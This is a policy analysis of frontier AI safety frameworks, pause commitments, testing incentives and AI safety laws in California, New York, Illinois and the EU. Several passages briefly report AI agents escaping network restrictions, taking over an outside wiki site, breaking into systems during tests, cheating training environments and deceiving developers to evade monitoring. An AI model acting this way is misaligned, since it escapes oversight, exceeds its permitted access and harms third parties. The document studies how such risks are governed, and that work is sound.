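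| Anthropic's position | Competitors' safeguards | Must it delay if its own safeguards fall short? |
|---|---|---|
| Clear lead | Any | Yes, while the lead lasts |
| Close race | Strong at every relevant competitor | Yes, until it matches them |
| Close race | Weak at one or more | No |
| Not enough evidence | Not enough evidence | No |

The third row is probably the usual case, given Amodei's estimate that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both duties to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines by how much they speed up AI research. A model that could help make a novel biological weapon but did not greatly speed up AI research would trigger neither duty.

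### Versions 3.1 to 3.4

Anthropic revised the policy four times in the next five months without changing these three scenarios.

| Version | Effective in 2026 | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 2 April | Clearer threshold for automated research; Anthropic may pause in cases the appendix does not cover |
| 3.2 | 29 April | The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers |
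| 3.3 | 26 May | New threshold for novel weapons; new rules for updates between Risk Reports |
| 3.4 | 8 July | Narrower threshold for automated research; unredacted reports go to at least 200 employees instead of all regular-clearance staff; Anthropic must disclose that it has made redactions |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) adds that the company "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even where the appendix does not require it. Anthropic accurately described this as a clarification, since it was already free to pause, and the sentence does not create a duty to do so. Anthropic's six-week training delay in November 2026 was a voluntary decision of this kind.

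The July change has more effect. Under it, the threshold is not met if AI tools make progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be but the overall rate is constant or slowing. Suppose a chip shortage would have halved the rate of progress and automated research brought it back to normal. AI would have doubled the rate, but the threshold would not be met. Anthropic made the change because it wants to detect runaway acceleration, and a steady trend might continue. The argument is reasonable, but the threshold also determines when outside review and the duties to delay apply. The change took effect one week before the date by which METR later thought Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold.

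### Why Anthropic changed the rule

In its explanation, Anthropic cited ambiguous tests and the difficulty of reaching the highest security levels on its own. Its main argument was that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this situation had "not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

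Anthropic also blamed the political climate. It had hoped that governments would see the danger and help coordinate safeguards by the time models reached the higher thresholds, but government policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. The company considered defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 in a way that would make compliance easy, but rejected this as contrary to the spirit of its own policy.

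Holden Karnofsky, who had helped develop if-then commitments, led the work on version 3.0. According to Williams and Freund, he called the move away from implied promises to pause unilaterally the biggest change in that version. He defended it by citing the effort ASL-3 had taken and security standards that were not yet achievable, and wrote that sufficient regulation "isn't looking likely". His change of position carries some weight because he understood the original idea well, though he has a financial stake in the company.

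Williams and Freund at first disliked the new version but came to view it more favourably. They thought Anthropic could have kept its promise and fallen behind, or kept it and used the exception in the footnote, which would have tempted the company to understate the risk it was adding. They preferred the third option, dropping the promise openly and publishing more. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause.

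Williams and Freund still saw losses. Under the old policy, releasing a model without adequate safeguards would have been a scandal, and a pause would have been a credible warning that might have prompted others to act. If Anthropic admits to high risk in a Risk Report and then justifies release, that will not have the same effect. Other companies might also copy the weaker commitments without the added transparency. Williams and Freund argued that if collective action is the problem, Anthropic should press harder for regulation than it has.

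### Was it a broken promise?

Some critics complained that Anthropic had let people believe its promise was binding. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reproduces criticisms by the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin, who wrote that version 3.0 "abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop" when the company cannot give enough assurance about risk. Amodei replied with a list of costly choices Anthropic had made for safety, including delaying Mythos and aggressively filtering biology, and thezvi agreed that the cost was substantial. These choices are good evidence that Anthropic will sometimes give up money for safety, but weaker evidence of what it would do if it thought a pause was a mistake, which is when a commitment matters most.

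The accusation that Anthropic broke its promise is stronger when judged against the 2023 text than the 2025 one. In 2023 Anthropic committed to pausing, with an exception only for an extreme emergency. From October 2024 a careless rival was enough to justify an exception, although the exception was still in a footnote while the promise was on the first page. Anthropic withdrew the promise before it had to meet the most demanding part, and did not release a model in violation of the old rule.

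### When a promise to pause alone is credible

If a lone pause makes the world less safe in 2026, it probably would have done so in 2023 too, when Anthropic already had strong competitors. The original promise made sense if Anthropic expected to finish its safeguards in time and never have to pause, which is what happened with ASL-3. It also made sense if Anthropic expected governments or rivals to join in before the harder levels arrived, and the company's own account confirms that it hoped for this. The promise therefore depended partly on what others would do, and by 2026 Anthropic thought they had not done what it had hoped.

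This explains the change but does not settle whether a lone pause is worthwhile. Let q be the chance that others follow, B the benefit if they do, and L the loss if they do not. A pause is worth making when:

q × B > (1 − q) × L, or q > L / (B + L)

If the loss is a quarter as large as the benefit, a 20% chance that others will follow is enough to justify pausing. Anthropic's argument assumes that this chance is very small. Williams and Freund argue that the pause itself might raise it by serving as a credible warning.

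Amodei thinks competitors copy a responsible practice because it attracts staff and customers, an effect he calls the "Race to the Top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice persuaded them, and reports that those companies then usually become much more interested in it. Rivals did adopt frameworks and weapons classifiers after Anthropic did, but those steps required far less sacrifice than a long halt would, so they are weak evidence about whether competitors would copy a halt. Amodei also thinks the effect is stronger when the company setting the example is in the lead, and a long pause would put that lead at risk.

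The loss also depends on the length of the pause. A company could lose its place at the frontier during an open-ended halt while it works towards SL5, but it would not during a six-week halt. Anthropic's argument against the old rule is therefore strong for long pauses but weak for short ones, and version 3.0 dropped the promise to pause for both. Anthropic could have kept an unconditional promise to pause for up to, say, three months and made anything longer depend on competitors.

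### Rivals' facts and the developer's own

A rule about a developer's own safeguards is much easier to apply than one that depends on its competitors.

| Clause | Facts it depends on | Who can check them | Result if the facts are unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's promise up to version 2.2 | Its own models and safeguards | Its staff, and outsiders with access | Safeguards stay compulsory, if the company applies them as a precaution |
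| OpenAI's marginal-risk clause | Also a rival's released model | In part, anyone with access to that model | OpenAI's original requirement stands |
| Anthropic's clear-lead scenario | Also every rival's unreleased projects | Mostly the rivals themselves | No duty to delay |
| Anthropic's matching scenario | Also the safety case of every relevant rival | The rivals, and any reviewers they admit | No duty to delay |

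Anthropic concedes in the appendix that it will often lack the information to know whether a scenario applies. Conditions that cover every competitor are also hard to satisfy. If a company has five relevant rivals, and each independently has an 80% chance of having strong safeguards, the chance that all five do is 0.8^5, or about 33%. In the other 67% of cases, at least one rival lacks strong safeguards, which would remove Anthropic's duty to match the others and could let OpenAI relax its requirements.

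The underlying change, according to Williams and Freund, is that Anthropic now starts with weaker safeguards and adds more if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. It used to start with strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals did not keep up. When nobody knows what rivals are doing, the arrangement now favours proceeding, where it once favoured safeguards.

A drafter who accepts the collective action argument can still put the burden of proof on the developer, so that the halt applies unless the developer shows an outside judge that a named rival is close behind and lacks comparable safeguards. This rule would sometimes hold back a company that could not prove in time that its rivals were reckless, even when they were. A government institute that already tests several companies' models could supply some of the evidence without passing one company's secrets to another, though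 it would know little about models not yet submitted for testing.

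## Effects on testing effort and safety investment

A developer can avoid a halt either by having the safeguards ready when its model reaches the threshold or by testing so lightly that it never finds out the model has reached it. Drafters want developers to build the safeguards, but whether they do depends partly on how much they would save by testing lightly.

### A model of the developer's choice

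Suppose a developer is about to train a new model and has to decide whether to build the safeguards now. Let q be the chance that the model crosses the threshold and d the chance that testing detects the crossing. A detected crossing halts work for T weeks at a cost of c per week. An undetected one costs the developer L, through fines, lawsuits or a damaged reputation. If the developer doesn't prepare, its expected cost is:

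q × [d × T × c + (1 − d) × L]

Suppose, for illustration, that q is 0.5, a halt lasts eight weeks and costs $50 million a week ($400 million in all), and the safeguards cost $100 million.

| Developer's position | Thorough testing (d = 0.8) | Weak testing (d = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Unprepared, a missed crossing costs nothing | $160m | $80m |
| Unprepared, a missed crossing costs $400m | $200m | $200m |
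| Unprepared, a missed crossing costs $600m | $220m | $260m |
| Safeguards built and running | $100m | $100m |

If a missed crossing costs nothing, a developer that tests thoroughly will pay $100 million for safeguards to avoid an expected loss of $160 million. A developer that tests weakly expects to lose only $80 million without them, so it does not build them. If a developer can choose how thoroughly to test, its cheapest option is to test weakly and build no safeguards.

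Thorough testing is cheaper than weak testing when a missed crossing costs $600 million. The two cost the same when L = T × c, here $400 million, because missing a crossing then costs as much as the halt it avoids. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, so it would take at least 400 violations for fines alone to reach the break-even point.

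If the required safeguards are already in place, finding that a model has crossed a capability threshold no longer triggers a pause, so the developer has no reason to test weakly to avoid one. It might still skimp on tests to save money and time.

The formula fits a rule that applies once tests have shown the dangerous ability. Under precautionary activation, weak tests offer less of an escape.

Nobody outside the companies knows the real value of c. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published what its 2026 halts cost. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced its training delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The rise suggests that investors did not expect the delay to be ruinous, but it doesn't show that they liked it, because the shares had been trading for less than two weeks and the announcement came in a long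 essay that also covered other subjects.

### How the rule drove Anthropic's ASL-3 work

The best evidence that a threshold can make a company build safeguards comes from Anthropic. In February 2026 the company wrote that it had hoped its policy would be "an internal forcing function", making safeguards a requirement for launching and training models. It said the policy had led it to build classifiers to meet the ASL-3 standard.

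Holden Karnofsky, who advised the company on carrying out the policy, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that researchers prioritized the classifiers largely because the policy created pressure to resist jailbreaks. Much of the effect was on coordination. Engineers had to fit the classifiers into customer-facing systems and keep them working as those systems changed. Other staff handled complaints about wrongly blocked requests, ruled on exemptions, and made sure that partner companies ran the same protections. These people had different managers and priorities and did not all agree about the danger. Because the company had publicly declared the goal, the Responsible Scaling Officer could ask all of them to work towards it.

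Karnofsky believes that Anthropic's models would not have become so resistant to jailbreaks without something very like the policy. He is judging his own project, and there is no identical company without a policy to compare it with. But he is "pretty uncertain" that the result justified the effort, which makes his account more believable than a simple success story.

He sees mixed effects on security. The policy led Anthropic to hire more security staff, which he thinks was good, and to concentrate on a few measures that seemed most important for ASL-3, especially limits on outgoing data. He worries that the company neglected many small, dull improvements that would have protected it against a wider range of threats. Staff also disagreed about the target. Some thought they had to stop even sophisticated employees with authorised access to the weights, which he considers unrealistic in the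 time available. Others aimed for a lower level of security, which he thinks Anthropic would probably have reached without the data limits. A vague requirement can therefore lead a company to invest heavily in a measure it doesn't need for compliance.

When staff proposed exempting a customer from a classifier or changing how a classifier worked, colleagues often pointed out that the company would have to explain the change in its next update to the ASL-3 safeguards report. Publishing such reports can encourage this scrutiny without any threat of a halt.

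### Staff and computing power moved to safety in 2026

Anthropic's largest documented transfer of staff began in April 2026, two months after it dropped its commitment to pause. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), about 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers left pretraining and reinforcement learning to work on safeguards, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before its members could return to their old work, and most had done so by early summer.

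In the same month, the company froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks it trains models on. Over about a month, it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for faults, such as letting a model pass by cheating, and returned them to use only after repairs.

This is good evidence that Anthropic will move people to safety work when it is worried, but weak evidence for the old rule. The company attributed the security push to the danger itself, because its Mythos model was now valuable enough to attract well-resourced attackers and staff were using far more autonomous agents. However, the return criteria worked rather like a pause conditioned on safeguards, since product development waited until the protections were ready.

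Anthropic's training delay in November, which came with a further transfer of staff, is closer to the if-then form. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that the company had decided to require better alignment and security for its next generation of models than it had at the time. Anthropic chose that condition itself, shortly before applying it.

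The break-in at Hugging Face did more than any threshold to prompt new investment at OpenAI, which now uses substantial computing power for monitoring. When OpenAI reopened its research systems under stricter controls, it prioritized safety and alignment work. In terms of the model, the company had discovered that failing to catch a problem could have serious consequences.

### Evidence of avoidance

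Karnofsky also describes the opposite effect, which appeared when Anthropic began preparing for the levels above ASL-3. Its leaders saw a reasonable probability of reaching those thresholds within two years. Staff generally understood that Anthropic would then have to protect the weights against state-backed attackers, and Karnofsky saw no plausible way to do so in time without a pause that might last years.

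A two-year halt at $50 million a week would cost $5.2 billion, so the model predicts strong pressure to avoid finding that a threshold has been crossed. Karnofsky reports "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant abilities, or that safeguards were on track, though he does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls. He had pushed for a year to change the policy, and this account supports his case, but it is also embarrassing for an employee to disclose. Williams and Freund accept that the old rules gave Anthropic a reason not to declare a threshold reached.

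The distant targets also stopped motivating people. Karnofsky felt the company could either gamble on projects that would probably waste effort or improve security gradually and hope the requirements would not apply soon. He concluded that such a rule works best when its target is ambitious but achievable.

Evidence from outside Anthropic is less direct. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given its testers just days to examine new models. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* notes that testers had six months for GPT-4. The Financial Times drew on eight people familiar with the matter, who also described fewer resources, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). OpenAI's head of preparedness replied that automation had let the company strike "a good balance", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI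 updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*.

OpenAI tested GPT-4 before it had a framework, so it tested for longer when no result could oblige it to stop. This fits the model's prediction, but OpenAI also faced much stronger competition by 2025, which would shorten tests even without a rule, and the people who spoke to the newspaper blamed the race to release.

Later New York Times reporting, carried in DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, describes the same pressure on testing. Months before the Hugging Face attack, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring new models during tests. The executives answered that testing had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. OpenAI said that it takes safety concerns seriously. The warning was about containment during tests,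 not whether a model had crossed a threshold, so the episode shows that the schedule took priority, but not that anyone wanted to miss a crossing.

Tests can also come too late to affect a release. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak in the cyber safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed this. However, Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported that the institute could not properly test the final version, and OpenAI released the model anyway.

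Anthropic changed its threshold for automated research twice in 2026, each time when its models were plausibly close to reaching it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that other companies had also weakened commitments without clear justification. Unless a company publishes a list of changes with reasons, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a revision is sensible or a retreat from its commitments.

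There is little public evidence of developers withholding the results of threshold tests, though such withholding is hard to detect. OpenAI did know in the spring of 2026 that its agents had taken over a dormant German wiki site, and it chose not to disclose this. It later said that this was not a security incident, and in September it began publishing regular reports on unauthorised behaviour, according to The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* (2026). A developer can also publish accurate scores but conceal that a model has crossed a threshold, by reporting only how the model performs with its safeguards on. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) therefore calls for developers to report results both with and without safeguards.

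Testing can also miss misalignment when a developer is trying to find it. After its models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic wrote that its audits before release "did not warn us" of misalignment that severe. None of the public cases proves that a developer chose a weak test to avoid a halt. Karnofsky's account shows that developers face pressure to do so, and the other cases show developers putting schedules ahead of testing.

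### What happened with vehicle emissions

Car makers in the United States face a similar rule. They may not sell a model until it has passed an emissions test, and they run most of these tests themselves. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had installed software in its diesel cars that ran the full emissions controls only when it detected a laboratory test. The cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the road. Researchers at West Virginia University had exposed the discrepancy by measuring emissions while driving the cars.

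In 2017 Volkswagen agreed to pay $4.3 billion in US criminal and civil penalties over about 590,000 cars, or roughly $7,300 a car. The prospect of such a penalty did not deter the company, presumably because nobody there expected to pay it. In the model, L therefore has to be the penalty multiplied by the chance that somebody discovers the missed crossing. If that chance is 10%, the penalty has to be at least $4 billion for thorough testing to cost no more than weak testing.

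The comparison with Volkswagen has limits. Volkswagen committed deliberate fraud, and there is no evidence that an AI developer has rigged a threshold test. An AI developer also has less need to cheat, because it can argue about what "meaningful" help with a weapon means, whereas nitrogen oxide emissions have a numerical limit. Anyone can buy a car and test it on the road, but outsiders need the developer's permission to test a model that it uses only internally.

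*The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) draws on aviation, medicines and financial auditing to argue that developers design their own evaluations to confirm that a model is ready to launch, rather than to find as many failures as possible.

### Changing the incentives

With **outside testing**, the developer no longer controls d, the chance of detection. If independent testers raise d from 0.4 to 0.8, the unprepared developer's expected cost rises from $80 million to $160 million, and paying for the safeguards becomes worthwhile even without a penalty. For this to work, the release has to wait for the testers' result on the final version, which did not happen with GPT-5.5.

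**Penalties for missed crossings** should grow with the cost of the halt the developer avoided. A fixed fine large enough to deter a company from skipping a two-week halt may be too small to deter it from skipping a two-year one. If the penalty is twice the cost of the avoided halt, the developer breaks even when the chance of discovery is 50%. Penalizing every miss would be unfair to developers that tested well and were unlucky, so the rule should set a minimum testing effort and penalize only developers that fall short of it. Penalties should also be lower for developers that report their own mistakes, because otherwise a developer that discovers a missed crossing after release has a strong reason to keep quiet.

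**Credit for early preparation** can persuade a developer to invest in safeguards even if the credit is small. The developer that tests weakly expects to lose $80 million if it does nothing and would have to pay $100 million for safeguards, so a credit worth a little over $20 million changes its decision. A regulator could, for example, assess safeguards before the model reaches the threshold and let the developer continue without a halt when it does. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could commit to minimum staffing or investment for its safety goals. Such a commitment is easy to check, but a company could meet it by spending money on the wrong protections.

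Karnofsky's point about achievable targets also applies here. A drafter can divide a distant requirement such as SL4 into stages that each take about a year or less, and give credit for each. The full requirement still has to apply at the threshold, or developers could use the stages to proceed with unfinished safeguards.

Rules that apply equally to rivals reduce how far a company falls behind when it pauses. Karnofsky thinks some companies not far behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. A marginal-risk clause deals with this by lowering the requirement, whereas an equal rule keeps the requirement and applies it to everyone.

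A rule that applies equally to all developers can also weaken the incentive to prepare. Suppose that $30 million of the $50 million weekly cost is ground lost to competitors. If no developer is prepared and all halt together, an eight-week halt costs each of them $160 million. With thorough testing, the expected cost of not preparing is then $64 million, less than the $100 million cost of safeguards, so nobody builds them. If one developer is prepared, it can continue while the others wait, and the halt again costs each of the others $50 million a week. The incentive therefore depends on each company believing that a rival will be ready, which early credit makes more likely.

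Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. If that body set common thresholds, no member could gain an advantage by adopting a looser one. But all three companies would benefit from a threshold that none of them expected to reach soon, so people from outside the industry should have a say in setting it.

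## What current law requires when safeguards fall short

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier AI, but none requires a developer to stop work because a safeguard is missing. All three laws require the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so a developer must stop only if its framework says it will. The European Union goes further, because the European Commission can have a model restricted or withdrawn. Developers that signed the EU's Code of Practice have also agreed not to proceed while a model's risk is unacceptable.

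### SB 1047, the bill that would have required a halt

In August 2024 California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, which covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost of over $100 million. Before training such a model, a developer would have needed cybersecurity protections, the ability to shut the model down completely, and a written safety protocol. The developer could not then have released the model, or used it for anything beyond training and evaluation, if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a "critical harm". Critical harms included mass casualties from a biological weapon and $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

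A developer without the required security could therefore not have trained a model, and one whose model posed an unreasonable risk could not have released it or used it internally. The state's Attorney General could have asked a court to order a developer to stop. Fines would have been capped at 10% of the cost of the model's training computation for a first violation that caused harm or an imminent threat, and at 30% for later ones. For a model trained with $1 billion of computation, the caps would have been $100 million and $300 million.

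SB 1047 set no capability thresholds and did not list the safeguards needed against misuse. The developer would have decided whether the risk was unreasonable, and a court would have reviewed that decision only if the Attorney General sued.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He argued that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, although smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. This objection is much weaker against a rule triggered by a model's tested abilities, but such a rule still needs a simple way to decide which models to test, and computing power is the usual one. On 29 September 2025 California enacted SB 53, which kept the 10^26 figure but dropped the halt.

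### The laws in late 2026

| Law | What a developer must do if safeguards fall short | Who judges | Maximum penalty | May the developer amend its own framework? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026 | Whatever its framework promises | The developer, then the Attorney General and a court | $1 million per violation | Yes, if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days |
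| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Whatever its framework promises | The developer, then the Attorney General and a court | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | Yes, on the same terms |
| Illinois SB 315, framework and audits from 1 January 2028 | Whatever its framework promises | The developer and a yearly auditor, then the Attorney General and a court | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | Yes, on the same terms |
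| California SB 813 and AB 1405, signed in September 2026 | Nothing | Nobody, since developers need not hire an auditor | None under SB 813 | Not covered |
| EU AI Act, enforceable since 2 August 2026, with its Code of Practice | Reduce the risk; signatories of the Code must not proceed until it is acceptable | The developer, then the Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes, if it gives the Commission's AI Office the new version |

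### SB 53: publish a framework and follow it

The main duties in SB 53 fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), such a developer must write, publish and comply with a framework that describes its approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, the protections that follow from them, security for unreleased model weights, and the risks of internal use.

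The framework must also describe how the developer reviews the adequacy of its protections when it decides to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company. SB 53 does not define "adequacy" or specify what the developer must do if the review finds a gap. A developer that promised only to consider the review could still release the model without breaking the law.

The words "comply with" in SB 53 nevertheless make a voluntary promise legally binding. If OpenAI released a model at its High threshold with no safeguards, it would violate SB 53 as well as its own policy.

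Only the Attorney General can sue, and the fine depends on how severe the violation is. If a halt costs a developer $50 million a week, the largest fine for one violation is less than the cost of halting for three and a half hours. Total fines could be much larger, because the act does not specify whether each day or each model counts as a separate violation. The act provides for court orders only to protect whistleblowers, so an Attorney General who wanted to stop a release would need authority from other state law.

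A developer can also change its framework before releasing a model. The act requires no advance notice and gives the developer 30 days to publish a material change and a justification. On a literal reading, a developer could loosen a requirement, release a model the next day and publish the change four weeks later, though it would risk a claim that the old version, still on its website until then, was misleading.

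Missing safeguards are hard to see from outside, so whistleblower protections may matter more than the fine. An employee responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents can report a violation to the Attorney General, and the developer may not retaliate. Developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, but the act does not empower the office to order a halt in response.

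Developers must report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, but the definition leaves out many safeguard failures. Theft of weights or loss of control counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring counts only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI therefore probably had no duty to report the agent that got past its network restrictions in September 2026, although the company thought the failure serious enough to halt training.

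Under another clause, SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal government body. If a federal agency's contract required a model without certain safeguards, California might be unable to enforce the developer's promise to keep them.

### How New York lost its bar on deployment

New York came closer to legally requiring a halt. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 19 December 2025, barred large developers from deploying a frontier model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to the law firm Orrick (2026). Developers also had to put safeguards in place before deployment. Michael Atleson, a lawyer at DLA Piper, told Cybersecurity Law Report that such duties were "fundamentally different" from a duty to describe risks.

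Lawmakers later removed the bar on deployment. Hochul had signed the act on condition that they would amend it, and according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), the changes she proposed amounted to a complete rewrite. She signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) lists the bar among the provisions removed, along with a yearly independent audit and fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The new text closely follows SB 53.

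The original bar had a weakness, because a developer cannot tell from the words "unreasonable risk" which safeguards would be enough. Lawmakers removed the duty when they could have fixed it by naming capability thresholds and the safeguards required at each.

The amended text published by the New York State Senate keeps one bar on development. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the regulator's costs. The statement gives the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts. Illinois has a similar rule. Both rules apply from 1 January 2027, and the penalty for not filing in either state is $1,000 a day. A company with poorly protected weights may therefore keep training in New York if it has filed and paid. The clause's wording is still a useful model for drafters because it makes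 a named condition a requirement for both development and deployment.

The regulator is a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. It may write rules to implement the act and consider further reporting requirements. It could probably use this power to make developers disclose missing safeguards, but the act does not authorise it to halt a model.

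### Audits in Illinois and California

Illinois' governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeats most of SB 53 and adds the yearly audit that New York dropped. From 1 January 2028, each large developer must hire an independent auditor to report on whether it has substantially complied. The auditor can see unredacted documents.

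The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on its findings. This rule might make Accenture ineligible to audit Anthropic, since the two share a business group. The developer may require the auditor to work on its premises and may restrict copying. These limits address the objection that outside reviewers are a security risk, without giving the developer control over the findings.

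The auditor checks whether the developer follows its own framework and assesses the developer's internal controls. If the framework requires only weak safeguards and the developer has them, the audit should be favorable. The auditor cannot stop a release, and its report can arrive late. Suppose a developer drops a required safeguard in February 2028, the auditor reports it the following January, and the developer takes its full 30 days to publish the report, a year after the safeguard was dropped. If ability doubles every four months, the newest models by then will have eight times the ability of those the audit covered.

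California took a lighter approach in September 2026. SB 813 directs a state agency to set criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in AI risk. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, according to CIO Dive. The office of SB 813's sponsor called the bill a "voluntary flexible framework" (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney), and the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) does not require an audit as a condition of developing or deploying a model.

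Developers may still want an audit, because if somebody sues over harm from a model, an audit to a recognised standard is relevant evidence, though not conclusive. The law may also help create the kind of organisation whose absence Anthropic gave as its reason for not promising broader outside review.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public dispute over SB 53 began about five weeks after the law took effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of breaking its own framework and therefore the law (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). OpenAI's 2025 framework calls for safeguards against a misaligned model at that level, and the group found no sign that OpenAI had put them in place before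 deployment.

OpenAI replied that the extra safeguards were necessary only when High cyber capability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and pointed out that it had clarified this in the safety report published with the model. Its tests and its Safety Advisory Group had found no long-range autonomy, so it believed the requirement did not apply.

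The outcome under SB 53 depends on which reading is right and on what the model can do.

| What the framework requires | What is true of the model | Did OpenAI violate SB 53 if the safeguards were missing? |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards for every model that is High in cybersecurity | OpenAI treated it as High | Yes |
| Safeguards only if the model also has long-range autonomy | It lacks long-range autonomy | No |
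| Safeguards only if the model also has long-range autonomy | It has long-range autonomy that the tests missed | Arguably, but this would be hard to prove |
| Safeguards only if the model also has long-range autonomy | Nobody can tell | It depends on who has to prove what |

The last row may be the realistic case. OpenAI acknowledged that it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relies on substitute tests. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not rule out long-range autonomy, since an earlier, less advanced model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Under a precautionary standard, that doubt would have been enough to require the safeguards. But in a lawsuit under SB 53, the Attorney General would normally have to prove the violation, so the doubt would favour OpenAI.

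If OpenAI's clarification narrowed the requirement rather than just explaining what the words had always meant, it was arguably a material change, and OpenAI had to publish a modified framework and a justification within 30 days. Otherwise, it did not have to publish anything. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode rejected the company's account, writing that the documents did not look ambiguous to him and that OpenAI should have admitted the lapse or updated its plan before the release.

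Under the act, a false statement about compliance is not a violation if it was reasonable and made in good faith, so OpenAI's claim to be compliant might be lawful even if it was wrong. The act makes no such exception for failing to follow the framework itself. But to find such a failure, a court would have to decide what the framework required, which is harder when the wording is vague. An honest misreading might also reduce the fine, which depends on severity.

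California's Attorney General did not publicly settle these questions. A representative told Nolan that the department was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation.

The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged violation embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little. A developer may adopt almost any plan and change it as needed, provided that it follows the plan and does not lie about it. He is right that the standard is low, and it also gives developers a reason to make vaguer commitments. Suppose one framework promises that expert testers will need at least 30 hours to defeat the safeguards, and another promises "robust" safeguards. If testers defeat both in 28 hours, the first company has broken the law and the second can argue that it has not, even though both provided the same protection.

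A company can further reduce its legal exposure by keeping its voluntary commitments separate from the document it writes to comply with the law. OpenAI has a *Frontier Governance Framework* for Californian and European law alongside its *Preparedness Framework*. SB 53 defines a framework broadly, as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, so the Attorney General could argue that both documents count. A developer that put its firmest promises only in a voluntary document would argue that the voluntary document doesn't count.

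Legislators could require courts to adopt the stricter of two reasonable readings of a company's promise, much as courts often read an unclear contract against the party that wrote it. By itself, this rule might lead companies to replace vague promises with clear but weak ones. It would work better in a law that also set a minimum level of safeguards.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate their models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity, whether or not they have promised to. The act presumes systemic risk when a model's training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. The duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

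Developers can meet the EU AI Act's safety and security requirements by following the Safety and Security chapter of a voluntary Code of Practice, according to the European Commission (2025). Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral AI and Anthropic committed in July 2025 to sign the Code, and Meta refused, according to *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice*. Meta must still comply with the act and show its compliance another way.

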